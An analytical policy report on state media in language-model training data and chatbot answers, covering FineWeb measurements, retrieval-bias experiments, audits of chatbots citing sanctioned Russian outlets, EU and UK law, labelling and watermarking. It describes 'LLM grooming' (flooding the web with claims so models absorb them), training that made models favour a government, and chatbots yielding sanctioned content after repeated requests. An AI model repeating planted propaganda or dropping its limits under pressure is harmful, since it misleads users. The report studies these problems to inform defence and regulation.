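Li and colleagues measured how much state media web crawls contain. They took State Media Monitor's list of outlets, had a language model propose a web address for each one, and checked the addresses by hand, which left 1,183. They then extracted every matching page from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web crawls that developers use to train language models. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages. About 58 million of these are distinct, because FineWeb keeps a new copy of an article each time a crawl picks it up.

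Among the English pages, the share from outlets whose coverage a government controls rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. That figure is easy to misread, because it is a share of state media pages only, and these make up a tiny and shrinking part of the English web. Multiplying the two shares gives a different picture:

| Share of English pages in FineWeb | First crawl, 2013 | Last crawl, 2025 |
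|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets hold only slightly more of the English data than they did in 2013, and about half of what they held at their peak in early 2017. The biggest change is that independent public broadcasters have almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute the 2016 shift to a doubling of controlled pages, and the shift that began in 2024 to publishers telling crawlers not to collect their pages. They infer the second cause from page counts, which fell several-fold for independent outlets and much less for controlled ones, though a change in how the crawler picks pages could also have contributed. Their explanation is plausible because a propaganda outlet has almost no reason to refuse crawlers, unlike a broadcaster that wants to protect its journalism.

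The percentages also depend on how outlets are classified. Li and colleagues applied State Media Monitor's 2025 classification, including its new label for the American broadcasters, to every year. With the 2022 classification, the controlled share still rises sharply, from 33% to 82%.

State media makes up a larger share of the pages in languages with little other text online. It supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian, mostly from controlled outlets, but only 1.0% of the Russian pages and 0.2% of the Chinese. It also supplies 7.0% of the Hausa pages, but almost all of that comes from independent broadcasters, so a high share does not always mean propaganda.

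None of this proves that the articles change what a model writes. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this in *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in 2026. According to Li and colleagues, Waight's team identified Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training data and trained models further on it, which made the models more favourable towards the Chinese government. This is good evidence of cause and effect. The strength of the effect in a commercial chatbot depends on how much state media the company used and on later training, and companies disclose little about either.

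### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove state media before training starts, as Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, did for TildeOpen, its open model for European languages. The share of text lost varies greatly by language. Dropping every state-controlled outlet would remove about one page in 550 from the English data, but at least a tenth of all the text in Uyghur and nearly a twentieth in Belarusian, languages in which developers already have too little text.

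Filtering by web address also misses copies, such as an RT article that a site other than rt.com has reposted or that a language model has rewritten for an unbranded news site. A model trained without Russian state media may be worse at recognising its claims or explaining Moscow's position to someone who asks. Developers could instead keep the articles and label them with the outlet's name and owner. This would preserve text for small languages, but whether the labels would change a model's later answers would need testing.

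### What a model does with the articles it retrieves

Li and colleagues also tested retrieval by asking a model to choose which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. They asked in English and in the languages of the countries claiming the territory, so they asked about Crimea in Russian, Ukrainian and English. The model answered with no retrieved articles, with Wikipedia articles, or with state media. The state media came either from the country whose language the question was in or from all the claimants.

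Their measure of bias compares how often the answers match Wikipedia's view of who controls the territory:

(matches in the controlling country's language − matches in the rivals' languages) ÷ matches in the rivals' languages

If answers in the controlling country's language matched 80% of the time and answers in the rivals' languages 40%, the bias would be 100%. With English-language articles from one country's state media, the bias exceeded 100% for two of the four models, Llama 3.1 and Command-R. Articles in the country's own language had less effect. Li and colleagues suggest that the articles aimed at foreigners may be more slanted, or that the models' answers may shift more readily toward a view presented in English, but they did not separate the two explanations.

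Retrieving Wikipedia articles made the English answers more accurate (again measured as agreement with Wikipedia) in seven of eight comparisons. Retrieving state media made them less accurate in eight of sixteen comparisons, more accurate in two, and about the same in six. Mixing the claimants' outlets made every model more consistent across languages and less biased, but their accuracy was lowest with this mix, so combining both sides' propaganda is a poor substitute for a reliable source.

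The experiment exaggerates what a user would normally encounter, because its state media settings contained only state media, whereas a commercial chatbot searches the whole web and may find Reuters or a court ruling alongside RT. The measure also favours Wikipedia, since a model that has just read Wikipedia will tend to agree with it. The models date from 2024, and nobody has yet shown that the results hold for current ones.

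### What the audits found

For *Talking points*, an ISD investigation, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek 15 questions about the war, three on each of five topics. Each chatbot received the questions in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, which produced 300 responses. The researchers used new accounts and connected through countries where each language is spoken. Nearly 18% of the responses cited a source that ISD attributes to the Russian state.

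The wording of the question mattered a good deal:

- Neutral questions, such as whether Ukraine was having trouble recruiting soldiers, produced such sources in 11% of responses.
- Questions that assumed a pro-Russian view did so in 18%.
- Requests that demanded evidence for such a view, usually from someone claiming to be a journalist, did so in 24%.

Each percentage is based on 100 responses to only five questions, so one unusual question could change it noticeably. The language of the question made little difference. ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources, with nearly three times as many for the slanted requests as for the neutral questions. Grok also linked to individual posts on X, including some by RT journalists. Gemini cited the fewest Russian sources and sometimes declined to answer.

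ISD's 18% figure includes citations of Russian government pages, which the broadcasting ban does not cover, as well as listed outlets such as RT and EADaily, so it is not a rate of illegal answers. ISD also counted citations regardless of how the answer used them, so a response that quoted a Russian source to dispute it would still count.

In June and August 2026, the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tested whether six chatbots would provide banned material to someone who wanted it. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok reproduced headlines, links and word-for-word excerpts from sanctioned outlets and did not consistently mention the sanctions. Google's Gemini and Vibe, from the French company Mistral, at first withheld the material but supplied it after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused throughout. Euronews' *AI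 chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) adds that some chatbots supplied the material even after their software had opened pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than RSF's, which was that the sanctions were failing to achieve their objective. People who ask a chatbot for RT by name already know about RT and could probably find a mirror site, though the chatbot makes this easier. ISD's neutral questions are closer to what ordinary users ask, and one in nine responses to them cited a Russian state source. Meta AI's refusals show that the companies could comply, at least for requests as direct as RSF's.

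In a third test, reported by Euronews (2026) in July, 16.6% of responses from five models, questioned in three languages, contained material from a single website, that of the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation is under EU sanctions and was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. OpenAI objected that the study had used a retired model available only to developers, not the public ChatGPT. This is a fair reason not to apply the figure to ChatGPT, because the public product may search and filter differently. The foundation is not among the 32 outlets in the broadcasting ban. A case against a chatbot company over the foundation's articles would therefore rest on the asset freeze, and on the Commission's strained argument that free distribution can supply a listed person with an economic resource.

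### How many people click through

In the last quarter of 2025, AI chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits, or about 100,000 a month, to eight Kremlin-linked websites, including RT and Sputnik, according to Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026), which relays research by Insight News Media. ISD's audit of internet providers found that ten of the banned domains each had between one and ten million visitors a month worldwide. If the eight sites together received only ten million visits a month, chatbots would account for 1% of them, and the real share is probably lower. The count of chatbot visits is worldwide, so it does not show how many of the visitors were in the EU.

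Chatbots are therefore a minor source of traffic for these sites. But visits are a poor measure of exposure, because people use chatbots largely to avoid opening the pages themselves. Visit counts miss anyone who reads a chatbot's summary of an RT article without opening the article.

### Planted material or missing sources

Other researchers share the EEAS's suspicion that the Pravda network writes partly for machines. The suspected tactic, called "LLM grooming", is to flood the web with copies of a claim so that language models learn it in training or find it when they search. The best-known evidence comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In March 2025 it reported testing ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of 450 responses, and 56 responses linked directly to Pravda articles. NewsGuard also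 quoted John Mark Dougan, the former Florida deputy sheriff linked to DC Weekly, as telling an audience in Moscow that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this conclusion in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review later in 2025. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok and found that 5% of responses repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly to mark the claims as disputed. They attributed these results to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few or no reliable sources. For example, a rumour about a Ukrainian unit may appear only on Pravda sites because no serious newspaper thought it worth denying, so a chatbot that searches for it will find those sites.

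Much of the gap between the two results probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard tested claims that the network had already spread, where one would expect it to have the most influence. ISD asked broader questions about the war, and only two of the links in its 300 responses led to Pravda sites. The network therefore has little effect on the answers to most questions people ask. These figures can't show whether the network's operators intended to reach chatbots. Dougan's remark suggests that at least one person in that world had the idea, but he had an interest in making it sound effective and was not speaking for the operators.

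The two explanations, planted claims and missing sources, also overlap, because claims are easiest to plant on subjects nobody else has written about. The disagreement matters mainly for the remedy. If planting is the problem, companies should block the Pravda sites, which is easy. If missing sources are the problem, blocking those sites leaves the chatbot with no source or another dubious one, and only more coverage from reliable sources helps.

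Russian state outlets appear to supply far more English articles than Ukrainian ones do. After removing duplicates, Li and colleagues had 215,984 from Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian outlets. They sorted the facts in these articles into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 of which contained only Russian material. Private newspapers cover many of these topics, so the lack of Ukrainian material does not make them data voids. But the number of real voids will grow if independent publishers block AI companies' search crawlers as well as their training crawlers. Publishers can often block one and not the other, because some AI companies run separate crawlers for each.

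Most of the audits cannot show whether the Pravda network has influenced the models through training. They tested chatbots that search the web, so a Pravda link in an answer shows only that the chatbot found the page that day. To detect an effect on training, researchers would need to turn off search and compare models trained before and after the network grew. The experiment by Waight and colleagues makes such an effect credible in principle, but it concerned Chinese state media, which has been producing text for decades.

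### The question about Ukraine

In the fourth test case, a chatbot answers a question about the war by summarising an article from a banned outlet.

The company behind the chatbot is probably an operator under the Court of Justice's broad definition in the Saarbrücken case (C-67/25), because it built the system that searches for, selects and presents the article. The Commission applies the ban to search engines, as Science Feedback notes, and they also assemble results automatically for one person at a time. This weakens any defense that nobody at the company chose the article and that each response goes to one person rather than to the public. The regulation also applies to American companies, because it covers business done even partly in the EU.

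Whether the answer contains the *outlet's* content is a harder question, and it depends on the form the answer takes:

| What the chatbot returns | Position under the broadcasting ban |
|---|---|
| Word-for-word passages from an RT article, or a translation of it | RT's content on any reading |
| A summary that names RT and links to the article | Disputed as text, but the link helps people reach RT |
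| Passages from an RT article that another site has reposted | RT's content, though the company may not know it |
| A summary that names no source | RT's content only on a broad reading |
| An answer based only on training data | Hardly ever provable |

On the narrow reading, only what RT itself makes counts as its content, so a summary is the chatbot's own text. The company would still have a legal problem if it included a link, since the ban also covers anyone who enables or facilitates the distribution of RT's articles. This gives companies a bad incentive to delete the links and the outlet's name, which would strengthen their legal position but leave users unable to tell that they were reading RT's version of events.

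The defence of ignorance would rarely help with RT's own website, because every large AI company can obtain the list of banned outlets and RSF has told OpenAI what ChatGPT returned. The defence is more plausible for reposted articles. Maristany de las Casas found that when asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an English RT article on an Azerbaijani website. The article appeared next to verified sources, which made it look reliable. A company that blocks RT's domains could plausibly say that it did not know about this page, at least until the investigation was published.

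The Commission's exception for journalists who report objectively on a banned outlet's output does not fit the test case well. The user asked about the war, and the answer used RT's article as a source of facts instead of reporting on RT's coverage. A chatbot would come closer to the exception if someone asked how RT reported the killings in Bucha and the answer quoted RT, explained who owns it and set out what investigators found. Even that answer would fit imperfectly, because the exception refers to journalists and nobody with editorial responsibility reads a chatbot's answer before the user does.

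A total block would also shut out people with good reasons to ask what RT wrote, such as researchers, teachers and anyone checking a rumour. They have a right to receive information, a right that the judges in RT France's case did not need to examine closely. Most of these people would get what they need from a rule that let chatbots describe a banned outlet's claims, if they named the source and mentioned the sanctions, but not reproduce its articles or use them as ordinary evidence. The Commission would have to extend its journalism exception or write a new one. Maristany de las Casas asked the Commission in October 2025 to explain how the sanctions apply to chatbots' answers, but the July 2026 revision of its guidance did not do so.

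The user who asked the question has not broken the ban, because it does not prohibit reading. The user could break it by posting the answer on a blog, perhaps without knowing that a paragraph came from Sputnik.

In practice, the ban cannot be enforced against answers that rest only on training data, because no one can show that such an answer came from a particular article unless the model reproduces a memorised passage. Even if a company removed every listed outlet from its search, its model might still repeat claims it had learned from them.

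### ChatGPT becomes a search engine in EU law

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. No AI chatbot had received such a designation before, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing the risk that its service spreads illegal content. Illegal content includes material that the sanctions forbid anyone to distribute in the EU.

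The Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act does not decide whether a summary of an RT article breaks the sanctions, because the sanctions regulation is a separate law. But after that designation, OpenAI can hardly argue that ChatGPT is too unlike a search engine for the ban to apply, especially as it has treated ChatGPT as one in its own reports under the Act since 2024.

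The scope of the designation is less clear. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT often answers without searching anything, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". They point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, so the designation could similarly exclude ChatGPT's ordinary chat function. But OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search function, and they think the chat function arguably counts as one. Even if that argument fails, they expect the risk assessment to cover training data, because that data affects which sources ChatGPT selects and how it presents them.

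In the test case, an answer that links to RT therefore comes from the part of ChatGPT that the designation clearly covers. If the model gives RT's version from its training data, without a link, the Commission would first have to establish that the designation extends to related systems. Other chatbots have no such designation of their own. The sanctions still apply to them because the broadcasting ban has no minimum number of users, but their companies do not have to produce the assessments that would show regulators how often banned outlets appear.

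## Labels and duties for platforms and AI companies

When a chatbot repeats RT's account of a battle without naming RT, the user misses the most useful fact about the account, which is who is behind it. An origin label identifies that source, while an AI label shows that a machine made or altered what people are reading or watching.

Content can need an origin label, an AI label or both. If RT uses software to dub a news bulletin into Spanish, the bulletin needs an origin label because the Russian state funds RT, and an AI label because the voices are synthetic. If a covert Russian site pays a person to write an article, the article needs only an origin label. If a Danish newspaper publishes unchecked machine translations of its own reports, the translations need only an AI label.

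Lawmakers have found AI labels easier to require than origin labels. An AI company can mark everything its software produces without knowing who its customers work for, but someone must establish that an outlet belongs to a state before giving it an origin label. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), machine-readable marks show how content was made, not who made it, and companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose. This protects ordinary users' privacy, but it also means that a mark on one of Storm-1516's French articles could not lead investigators to Storm-1516.

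### Who marks and who labels under the AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets separate duties for providers, who put AI systems on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use them professionally. Providers must mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, for example with a watermark (a pattern hidden in the content) or information attached to the file. They must also provide a way to detect it. Deployers must add a label that people can see or hear when they publish deep fakes or AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

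The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" broadly to include people and events that could plausibly exist, so a realistic but fictional newsreader can count.

| What a state outlet publishes | Mark from the AI company | Visible or audible label from the outlet |
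|---|---|---|
| An article that a person wrote and software spell-checked | No | No |
| An article that software translated | No | Yes, unless the editorial exemption applies |
| An article that software rewrote or summarised | Yes | Yes, unless the editorial exemption applies |
| A real host's cloned voice speaking another language | Yes | Yes |
| A realistic invented newsreader | Yes | Yes |

The Commission treats machine translation, state broadcasters' cheapest way to localize content, as a minor alteration that needs no mark because the meaning should stay the same. Unreviewed translations still seem to need a visible label, since the Commission's examples of exempt text include machine translation only after human review.

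The duties extend to deployers outside the EU who foresee an audience inside it, and the Commission treats posting a deep fake on the open internet as enough to show this. Platforms and broadcasters that only carry other people's material are not deployers. The Commission encourages them to preserve the marks but cannot fine them under this law if they don't. People who use AI privately are also exempt, but someone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A commentator on a foreign broadcaster's payroll would therefore probably count as a professional.

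The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act left Article 50 largely unchanged. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, but according to the law firm Cobalt, the transparency duties still took effect on 2 August 2026. Only providers of generative systems already on the market got more time, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks. Publishers don't have to label old content retroactively, but they do have to label text that they generated before August and published later.

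Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities, which supervise product rules, do most of the enforcement, while the Commission's AI Office handles some systems, including those built into very large platforms. These regulators cannot easily collect a fine from a broadcaster in Beijing with no European assets, so the rules bind AI companies that sell in Europe much more tightly than they do foreign state media.

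A voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts and published by the Commission on 10 June 2026, translates the duties into practical steps. According to Munch (2026), *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, AI companies that sign promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can and to provide a detection tool whose results ordinary people can understand. Publishers that sign promise to use labels or icons that people will notice immediately, and to embed them in the content where possible. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so signatories can rely on it to show that they comply. About 190 organisations had signed by July, but the operators of a fake local newspaper have no reason to sign.

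### The editorial exemption in a state newsroom

AI-generated text needs no visible label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Commission's conditions, a reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, including the facts. Spell-checking or having an editorial policy that nobody applies is not enough. The exemption lapses if software makes substantive changes after the review. Readers should also be able to find the name and contact details of whoever is responsible.

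CGTN could claim this exemption for its articles. It has editors who can approve or reject a story and an owner who can take legal responsibility, and the Commission does not ask whether the editors are free to contradict their government. Munch notes that media organisations that sign the code may rely on their existing editorial procedures. Ofcom refused to transfer CGTN's licence because the Chinese Communist Party controlled the company that would have held it, but under the AI Act, firm editorial control allows a newsroom to publish machine-written text without an AI label.

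The fact-checking condition might narrow the exemption. An authority could argue that editors who must repeat their defence ministry's version of events do not really check facts. But officials who normally supervise product rules would then have to judge the quality of a newsroom's journalism. The Commission's guidelines also do not bind courts.

Staffing is a more practical test. In the earlier cost example, one editor per language handled 100 machine-translated items a day, which leaves less than five minutes per item in an eight-hour shift. An editor working at that pace could catch mistranslations but could hardly check facts. To qualify honestly, a broadcaster would need several editors per language or far fewer articles.

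Another EU law, the European Media Freedom Act, addresses both origin and AI. Under Article 18, very large platforms must warn media organisations before suspending their content if the organisations declare that they are editorially independent of governments, including foreign ones, and that they do not publish AI-generated content without human review. CGTN might be able to truthfully declare that humans review its AI content, but not that it is independent. If the AI Act's exemption had a similar independence condition, state-controlled newsrooms would have to label machine-written text even after review. Their readers would still learn only that a machine was involved, so an origin label would be a more direct remedy.

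The exemption gives a covert site a harder choice. The site must either admit that a machine wrote its articles or publish the name of a responsible person, and either could expose it. Operators who ignore the law will do neither, or will invent an editor, as the operators of DC Weekly invented its journalists.

### How platforms label state broadcasters

The large platforms began labelling state media voluntarily, after Russian interference in the 2016 US election. They chose different tests:

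| Platform | When labels began | What earns a label | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 2018 | Government or public funding | Blocked Russian state-funded channels worldwide in March 2022 |
| Facebook (Meta) | 2020 | Government control over editorial decisions | Banned RT worldwide in September 2024 |
| Twitter (now X) | 2020 | Government control over editorial decisions | Removed the labels in April 2023 |
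| TikTok | 2022 trial, over 40 countries from 2023 | Government control or influence over editorial decisions | Restricted recommendations of some state accounts outside their home countries in 2024 |

YouTube's funding test is easier to apply because an outlet's funding is usually public knowledge, but it puts a notice on PBS, the American public broadcaster, as well as on RT. The notices are worded differently, though a hurried viewer may see only that both outlets are government-funded. A test based on editorial control separates the BBC from RT but requires the platform to make a political judgment about each outlet.

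Twitter abandoned its state-media labels after a dispute over NPR. In April 2023, under its new owner Elon Musk, the company labelled NPR "state-affiliated", the term it used for RT, although its own policy had given NPR as an example of an editorially independent broadcaster. NPR stopped posting there. Twitter changed the wording for NPR and the BBC, then removed the labels from every outlet, including RT and Xinhua. NewsGuard reported that engagement with the English-language accounts of Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets rose by 70% over the following 90 days. Twitter had also stopped limiting how widely its software recommended such accounts, so removing the labels may not explain the rise.

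In November 2025, X started showing the country where an account is based. This is a crude origin label because it shows an account's location, not its employer. A VPN can distort the location, and a commentator in Tennessee whom RT secretly pays would correctly appear as based in the United States.

Meta, YouTube and TikTok still have policies for labelling state media, but since the bans on Russian outlets these matter mostly for Chinese, Iranian and Western broadcasters. The labels also apply to accounts, so a CGTN report loses its label when someone else re-uploads it or software rewrites it for another site.

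### What labels do to belief and sharing

People respond to origin labels if they notice them. Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation*, showed Americans election misinformation from RT. A label reduced its effect on them, but only when the label was too prominent to miss. Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski (2023), in *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling*, found a similar result for Russian and Chinese outlets on Facebook. They also estimated that Facebook's actual labels cut sharing of the outlets' posts by about a third and likes by nearly half.

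Liang, Zhu and Li (2022), in *The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing*, studied almost 50,000 tweets by ten Chinese media accounts before and after Twitter labelled them. Sharing fell at once and stayed lower, especially for political posts. The study is good evidence about the policy as a whole but weaker evidence about the labels themselves, because Twitter stopped recommending labelled accounts at the same time.

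AI labels have smaller effects. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that such labels made readers rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether or not the headlines were true. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) tested labels on persuasive messages about public policy. Most readers believed the labels, but the messages changed their minds as much as unlabelled ones did.

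These experiments suggest that an origin label would do more than an AI label to reduce the influence of generative state media. An AI label also penalises accurate machine-translated journalism along with propaganda. Neither label helps with unlabelled material, and labels may even make it more credible. Research on fact-checking warnings has found that readers who see warnings on some false stories tend to trust false stories without warnings a little more. If the same applies to state media labels, which these studies did not establish, a covert site would benefit from the labels on RT and CGTN.

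### Risk duties under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess, at least once a year, how their services could spread illegal content or harm elections and public debate. They must reduce these risks by reasonable and proportionate means, and independent auditors check their work. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. The Act does not require an origin label on state media.

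The measures listed in the Digital Services Act include prominent markings on images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic. The Commission points out that this covers fakes made with any tool, whereas the AI Act covers only those made with AI. It also makes marking the platform's job, and the platform is easier to find than the person who made the fake. But a platform may choose other measures instead. A label also doesn't make illegal content legal, so an RT video correctly labelled as AI-generated still breaches the EU's broadcasting ban.

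The duty is most useful against material that is legal when each item is judged separately. A network of fake local papers that copies TASS does not breach the broadcasting ban, but thousands of coordinated accounts promoting it before an election are a risk that a platform must address. The platform can act against fake accounts without proving which government runs them. But the duty gives little certainty about any particular post, and a platform can defend a weak response as proportionate.

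The Commission has opened cases that bear on foreign manipulation but has been slow to finish them. It started proceedings against Meta in April 2024 over deceptive advertising and disinformation, after researchers traced advertisements on its platforms to the Russian Doppelgänger operation. In December 2024 it opened an investigation of TikTok's handling of election risks, days after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election amid intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on the platform. The Commission had not made a finding on foreign manipulation in either case by the end of 2025.

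The Commission issued the first fine under the Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. It found that X's blue checkmark misled users because anyone could buy one, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. Researchers use advertising archives and platform data to find foreign operations, though none of the breaches directly concerned one. The US government objected strongly and soon barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the country. In January 2026 the Commission opened another case against X, over its chatbot Grok and its recommendation system. Any large penalty for a platform's handling of Russian accounts would now also cause a dispute with Washington.

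### Britain's high bar

British law takes a narrower approach, built around a crime. The National Security Act 2023 created an offence of foreign interference with three main elements:

- The person engages in prohibited conduct, such as coercion or misrepresentation. Misrepresentation can include lying about one's identity, or presenting true information in a misleading way.
- The conduct is for or on behalf of a foreign power, and the person knows this or reasonably ought to.
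- The person intends an interference effect, such as changing how people take part in politics, or is reckless about causing one.

Since March 2025 the offence has been a "priority offence" under the Online Safety Act. According to a minister's summary reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Elections* (2026), this requires platforms to have proportionate systems to prevent users from encountering content that amounts to the offence, limit how long it stays up, and remove it once they know about it.

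A platform sees a post and perhaps some account data, but it needs reasonable grounds to infer every element of the crime. For a bot's post, the relevant state of mind is that of the person who controls the bot. Using a bot therefore doesn't avoid liability, but the platform still has to infer what an unknown person in another country intended and who they were working for. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, acknowledged in a February 2026 letter that meeting the three conditions "is a high bar". Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with Ofcom relating to disinformation* (2026) also quotes her view that expertise in identifying foreign interference "will always lie outside Ofcom or the service providers". Ofcom planned to strengthen its codes later that year, including with crisis protocols for high-risk platforms.

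The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee was not satisfied with the explanation it had requested. In *Disinformation diplomacy*, it objected that the difficulty of proving a foreign power's involvement leaves British audiences exposed, and called for a legal duty on platforms to open their algorithms to scrutiny. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), X had declined to give oral evidence to the inquiry, citing its dealings with regulators, and referred the MPs to its published policies.

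As Dawes noted, Parliament deliberately set a high bar to protect free expression and legitimate attempts to influence policy. Ofcom's Online Information Advisory Committee (2026) defends this caution. In its first report, from October 2026, it wrote that disinformation poses real threats but that there are "perhaps even greater threats from overreacting". Its members describe disinformation and misinformation as deceptions and mistakes, and argue that the measures needed to eliminate them would end an open society. Parliament removed Ofcom's proposed powers over "legal but harmful" content in 2022 and kept only the committee.

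The advisers cite an official review that found Britain's defences "worryingly weak", and they list foreign interference among the specific harms worth tackling. Their argument against a general power to police false statements is strong, but it is weaker against a rule that targets concealment, because a reader who learns that Moscow runs a supposed Manchester newspaper can still read it and agree with it.

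### Whether anyone can tell that a machine made it

On 30 November 2026 the British government rejected calls in the House of Lords to ban AI deepfakes of politicians and candidates. Its reason was the lack of a "reliable" way to tell what is AI-generated, according to Mortimer (2026) in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*. Peers had raised a fake video of the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK, which police concluded did not meet the legal test for a crime. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, had also asked for stronger rules in its *Second reading briefing* on the bill.

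Research on automatic detectors largely supports the government's description. *Deepfake Detection in the UK* (CEPIC, 2026), a picture industry body's summary of a report commissioned by the British government, says that detectors often lose much of their accuracy outside controlled tests. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online. A standard measure of their performance fell by 45% to 50%, depending on the medium, compared with earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

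Even a good detector produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 political videos are deepfakes, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos would flag 900 fakes and 4,950 genuine videos. A platform that deleted every flagged video would mostly delete genuine political speech.

Watermarks are a different kind of evidence because the AI company adds them on purpose. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark for its chatbot, Claude. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, normally at random when several would do. With watermarking, a secret key and the preceding few words supply the randomness. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

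Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. As a simplified example, suppose the key gives every possible word a hidden score of 0 or 1, and that human writing averages about 0.5 while watermarked writing might average 0.6. A watermarked text of 100 words would then score about 60, which is two standard deviations above the 50 expected of human writing, and about one human text in 44 would score that high by chance. A watermarked article of 500 words would score about 300, which is about 4.5 standard deviations above the expected 250, and roughly one human text in 250,000 would score that high. If someone edited the article until its average fell to 0.55, about one human text in 80 would match its score, so the evidence would be too weak for a serious accusation.

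Anthropic acknowledges similar limits. The watermark is sparse in factual passages, where only one word may be correct, and a complete rewrite removes it. Anthropic's key cannot detect text from another company's model. A positive result shows that Claude was probably involved at some point, but not whether it wrote or edited the text, or who was using it. Unlike the Commission's rules, Anthropic's system covers translations, because Claude chooses every word in them.

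Article 50 also applies to models that anyone can download. But a text watermark usually depends on the program that runs the model, so people who run it on their own computers can leave the watermark out. If the security researchers are right that Storm-1516 used altered Llama models, its operators could do this. Honest users have no reason to leave it out. Mike Masnick makes a related complaint on Techdirt's *deepfakes* page that marking is most burdensome for people who use the technology properly.

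The government is therefore right that software cannot reliably tell real from fake, but this is a weaker reason to reject a ban than it sounds, because courts can use other evidence. In the Irish presidential election of October 2025, a fake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing and urged her supporters not to vote. Connolly could say that she had not withdrawn, and prosecutors could have looked for the account holder and the original footage. Britain has already criminalised creating intimate images without consent, as the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* notes, although such fakes are also hard to detect automatically.

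Unreliable detection is a good reason not to make platforms delete suspected deepfakes automatically. The Electoral Commission, which regulates British elections, is planning a more careful system. Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, reports that it would notify candidates about significant deepfakes so that they could confirm whether the footage is false. This would not work for an AI-rewritten article about the economy, because no one person can say that what it describes never happened.

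### Bot disclosure in American states

Since July 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to communicate with people in the state with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the aim is to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under the law, which covers only public platforms with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States. Other states, including Utah and Maine, have rules for chatbots in commercial dealings, but these rarely concern state media.

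Even if every operator complied, a Californian voter would learn only that a machine wrote the post. A Russian bot farm could truthfully label its accounts as bots without mentioning RT. The label would hurt the operation, since its accounts usually pretend to be Americans, but operators who already use false names have little reason to comply.

American courts have been less willing to accept rules on the content of deepfakes. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two California election deepfake laws, one because it conflicted with federal protection for platforms and the other because it violated the First Amendment. A requirement to disclose that a speaker is a machine is easier to defend than a ban on what the machine publishes, though the requirement still compels speech.

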